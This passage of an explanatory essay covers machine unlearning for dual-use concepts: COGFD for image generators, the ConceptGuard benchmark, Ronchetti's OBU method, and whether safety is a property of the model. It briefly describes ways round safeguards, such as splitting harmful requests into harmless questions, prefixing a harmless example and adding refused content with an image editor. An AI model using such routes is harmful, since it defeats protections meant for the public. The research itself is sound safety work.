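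To find out, biologists could divide the WMDP questions into those a well-trained outsider could work out and those that depend on having read a specific result. Researchers could then train increasingly capable models on filtered data. If scores rose on the first group and stayed near chance on the second, filtering would be withholding only the facts that can't be derived.

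## Removing harmful uses of a concept while keeping the concept

Pictures of children and pictures of wine are harmless, but most companies wouldn't want their image generator to draw a child drinking wine. Filtering the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the generator could learn about children and wine from innocent pictures and combine them on request.

Unlike violence, underage drinking has a fairly good definition, which is that someone below the legal age is drinking alcohol. On the classical account, deleting either attribute would erase the concept, but it would also leave the generator unable to draw children in one case or alcohol in the other. The definition doesn't help the developer because both attributes are worth keeping.

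Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, try to remove a harmful combination of concepts while keeping the individual concepts. Their method, COGFD, starts from a phrase such as "kids drink wine". GPT-4 lists the phrase's components (kid, drink, wine) and other phrases with the same theme, such as "minor imbibes wine". A second copy of GPT-4 checks the list. In one case, it narrowed "youth drinks beverage", which would also cover lemonade, to alcoholic beverages.

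Training then changes what the generator does with the listed combinations and protects their components. For a combination m with components c₁ to c_k, it minimizes

α · e^(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · e^(D(c₁) + … + D(c_k))

Here D measures how far the edited model's noise predictions for a prompt have moved from the original model's. The first term shrinks as the combination changes, and the second grows as the components change. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1, which strongly protects the components because changing the combination can lower the loss by at most 0.1, and a total shift of about 0.105 in the components would cancel that out.

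D covers only the first quarter of the drawing process, when the main shapes appear. Training on this quarter lowered the CLIP score for the erased combinations from 33.1 to 22.4, but lowered the score for their components only from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the last quarter instead lowered the score for the combinations only to 31.0.

They also erased 100 pairings of an object with a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style, and checked other pictures that shared the object or the style. Classifiers recognized 98.8% of the objects and styles before the edit. They still recognized 93.7% of the objects and 92.2% of the styles after COGFD, compared with 47.5% and 41.1% after ESD. Another method, SalUn, kept 91.6% of the objects but only 42.8% of the styles, so it apparently erased the pairings by erasing the styles themselves.

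Nie and colleagues tested harmful combinations using ten themes with 100 phrases each. They gave each method one phrase per theme, and people judged the pictures that the edited models generated for the other 99. COGFD produced fewer harmful pictures than the five other methods on every theme. However, GPT-4 wrote both the test phrases and COGFD's list of related phrases, which probably gave COGFD an advantage.

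Some of the themes are also questionable. One of the phrases under "Muslim & Pork" describes a Muslim teenager who is curious about pork dishes, and it's hard to see whom a picture of that would harm.

### A harder test

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested COGFD and other methods on SDXL, using ten pairs of individually safe concepts. A picture counted as a failure if it contained both concepts and an automatic judge classified it as unsafe. The original model failed on 77% of the prompts. COGFD reduced this only to 62%, and the best method, KSCU, to 55%. The reductions may be small partly because most of these methods were designed for an older version of Stable Diffusion.

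After COGFD, the model still drew the individual concepts 95.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% before. But its success rate at drawing both concepts in other pairs fell from 88.5% to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues count this drop as damage, although those pairs were also harmful, so some developers might welcome it.

Better generators make the problem worse. FLUX.1 drew both concepts for 99% of the harmful prompts, and nearly all of those pictures were judged unsafe. Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safer because it drew both concepts only 49% of the time.

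Many of the 51 pairs in the full collection are harmful only in some settings. A syringe with white powder is meant to suggest drug use, but nurses also dissolve powdered antibiotics before injecting them. A child in an arcade is meant to suggest underage gambling, but children are the usual customers of many arcades. Even a method that perfectly separated these pairs would remove some pictures that nobody objects to.

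### Stealing data and protecting it

In text, whether a concept is harmful often depends on what it is used for. Much of what someone needs to know to protect a computer network would also help them break into it. Kale and Harris built ConceptGuard to test whether unlearning can remove the harmful use of a concept and keep the harmless one. It contains 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, including cybersecurity, disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

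The harmful half of each pair comes from an existing collection of prompts with harmful answers by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 tagged each prompt with a concept that has both good and bad uses, and two graduate students merged the tags into broader concepts. GPT-5 then wrote a harmless question and answer about the same concept, keeping the structure of the harmful answer. In one pair, the harmful request is for a script that steals users' data, and the harmless one is for ways to protect that data. The students checked about 15% of the tags and 15% of the harmless halves.

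Judged examples therefore set the boundary between harmful and harmless uses, as they did for the image detectors, but here a language model made most of the judgments. The two halves may also differ in style because different models wrote the answers, so a method could partly succeed by distinguishing GPT-3.5's writing from GPT-5's.

Another model, GPT-5.4, scores the answers from 0 to 1, for helpfulness on the harmless questions and for harmfulness on the harmful ones. The contextual separation for a concept c is

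Sep(c) = Help(c) − Harm(c)

and the overall score is the average over concepts, weighted by their number of questions. A perfect model would score 1. A model that answers nothing scores 0, and so does one that gives thieves and network administrators equally good answers.

Kale and Harris first trained each model on both halves of the pairs and then applied an unlearning method to the harmful half. Besides gradient ascent and RMU, they tested SimNPO, which penalizes harmful answers for being likely, and UNDIAL, which retrains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of harmful words. For comparison, they trained one model on the harmless half alone and another on the harmless half plus refusals of the harmful prompts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the separation for Qwen 2.5 3B in the last column:

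| Version | Harm | Help | Separation | Separation (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Harmless half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
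| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The best unlearning method reached half the separation of the model trained only on harmless text, or slightly less. Teaching the model to refuse also did better than any unlearning method, though it had an advantage on the test because its training included the harmful prompts.

The gap is weaker evidence about removing harm than it seems. The Llama model trained on harmless text scored 0.44 higher than the untouched model, but 0.41 of that came from more helpful answers. Its harm score hardly changed, because the untouched model already gave few harmful answers. RMU left Llama with a harm score of 0.21, well above the 0.08 it had before Kale and Harris trained it to give harmful answers.

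That first training step also limits what we can learn from the test about removing knowledge from pretraining, the original training on huge amounts of text. The unlearning methods had to undo answers that the model had just memorized over ten passes through the data. Knowledge of hacking that a model picked up from thousands of web pages may be much harder to remove. The model trained only on the harmless half still has that earlier knowledge, so its harm score of 0.05 probably means that it could give many of the harmful answers but usually doesn't.

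Kale and Harris found that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. On the small Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts for all four methods, and robotics and surveillance were among the three worst. The ranking was different on Llama. Automation, for example, was in the top three for three of the methods on Qwen but in the bottom three for all four on Llama.

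This finding concerns which concepts separate well. The choice of method still strongly affects the overall level of separation, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.26 on the small Qwen model. But a developer who needs good separation for surveillance apparently can't get it just by switching to another of these methods.

### Protecting the harmless directions

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) addresses this problem by first identifying what the edit must leave alone. Its method, OBU, runs ConceptGuard's harmless training questions through the model, records the activations entering certain layers, and finds the few directions that account for 95% of the activations' strength. In the layers that OBU edits, these directions take up only 8% of the available dimensions on average.

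If the columns of V are those directions, the projector

P = I − VVᵀ

deletes everything along them. OBU applies P to the activations before they reach the edit, so an edit ΔW changes the layer's output for an activation h by ΔW·P·h. If h lies entirely along the protected directions, P·h is zero and nothing changes. Tu and colleagues protected "bird" in a similar way while they erased particular birds. With the projector in place, OBU trains the model to become worse at predicting passages about cyberattacks.

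Ronchetti also uses ConceptGuard's pairs to measure separation, but defines it as the share of harmless questions the model answers minus the share of harmful ones it answers. The quality of the answers doesn't affect these scores, so they can't be compared with Kale and Harris's. The table shows four models before and after applying the trained version of OBU. The last two columns give percentage accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on MMLU.

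| Model | Separation | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.77 → 0.96 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 0.22 → 0.33 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.01 → 0.00 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

On Qwen, OBU cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every harmless one. But the edited model did almost as well as before on the hazardous multiple-choice questions. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly steers the model toward refusing and leaves the facts in place.

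The results for SmolLM3 support that explanation. It answered nearly all the harmful requests before the edit, so OBU had almost no refusal behavior to strengthen, and its separation stayed near zero. Granite lost hazardous knowledge, but it also lost about 20 points on MMLU. It still answered 99.8% of the harmless questions, so the share of questions answered is a poor measure of answer quality.

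After OBU, placing a single harmless question and answer before the harmful request raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 15.8%. But further training on hacking texts didn't restore its accuracy on the hazardous questions within 100 steps. This is weak evidence of durability because the model had lost so little accuracy. Recovering half of the loss would have meant answering about 12 more of the 1,987 questions correctly.

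The projector also shows when a combination can't be removed this way. Suppose a layer represents a child drinking wine by adding the vector for a child, c, to the vector for wine, w. An edit that leaves both components exactly as they were has ΔW·c = 0 and ΔW·w = 0, so

ΔW(c + w) = ΔW·c + ΔW·w = 0

and the combination doesn't change either. A linear edit to that layer can affect the combination only if the network represents it with something extra, beyond the sum of its parts.

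Networks may often do this, since a text encoder processes the whole phrase and isn't limited to adding up the words' separate meanings. But Zhang and colleagues found that, in CLIP's space, pictures of their harmful pairs tended to lie near or between pictures of the separate concepts, with no clear cluster of their own. The generator may represent them differently from CLIP, though, and even in CLIP's space they could differ from harmless pictures along a direction that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

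### What the model can't see

Perhaps harmfulness is a relation between an output and the world, in which case deleting content could never remove it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a strong case for this in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email with a link to a malicious page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is on the page, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write all emails.

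They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed nonconsensual intimate images too, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus that evades immunity could both ask it in the same words. An attacker can also break an obviously harmful request into several questions like this one. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) raises the broader worry that harmful capabilities can emerge from combinations of seemingly harmless knowledge.

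Alternatively, a model could learn the relation that makes something harmful and suppress only that. This seems right when the prompt contains both sides of the relation, such as a child and a glass of wine, or a script and the purpose of stealing data. Models can also learn such relations to some extent. Zhang and colleagues trained an image detector on half of their pairs, and it caught 68% of the harmful pictures in the other half, compared with 21% for the untrained detector on the full test. However, its F1 score of 58% implies that about half of the pictures it flagged were harmless.

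But ConceptGuard tests only the relations that a model can detect from a request. A thief who asks how companies usually protect their customers' data is making the harmless request in the pair, and a model that separated the two perfectly would give a helpful answer. Phishing emails and viral proteins also involve a relation that the model can't detect, and more training on the content of requests won't reveal it.

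Wybitul therefore proposes requiring users to prove their identity or show a biosafety certificate before a model answers questions in sensitive categories. Wybitul estimates that requiring this for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. A certified researcher could still misuse the answers.

*ai safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. That seems a fair compromise, and one way to decide where a measure belongs is by how visible the relation is.

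### Erasure or a rule of conduct?

A model that learns to suppress a harmful relation has mostly learned a rule about what not to generate. To draw a child drinking wine, a generator must be able to draw children, draw wine and put two things in one picture. The developer wants to keep all three abilities, so COGFD adds an exception to the third. Similarly, a language model that can explain how to defend against an attack usually contains a good deal of information about how the attack works.

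This suppresses the harmful use rather than removing it, and people can often get around the suppression. Zhang and colleagues gave image editors a safe picture of one concept and asked them to add the other. When the results included both concepts, about 70% were unsafe. Someone could likewise take a picture of a child from a generator that refuses to draw the wine, then ask an image editor to add it.

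Harmful uses can still be erased when they depend on something that the harmless uses don't need. The details of a particular software vulnerability might be useful to attackers and hardly anyone else, and a developer could delete them without making the model much worse at explaining security. But the developer would then be removing content again, just a narrower body of knowledge. How much of a harmful use can be erased depends on how much of it is separate from the harmless uses, as with horses and donkeys.

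Unlike erasure, a rule of conduct also requires the model to recognize what it must refuse. A model can't refuse to draw underage drinking unless it recognizes it, so training the refusal may sharpen the concept the developer wanted to remove. However, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that erasing dual-use knowledge can leave blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. A model that knew nothing about hacking might help a hacker because it couldn't recognize what the hacker was doing.

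Like negative guidance, a rule of conduct gives less protection once anyone can download the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that even when a company runs the model on its own computers, suppressing outputs can't control what people later do with the outputs they get.
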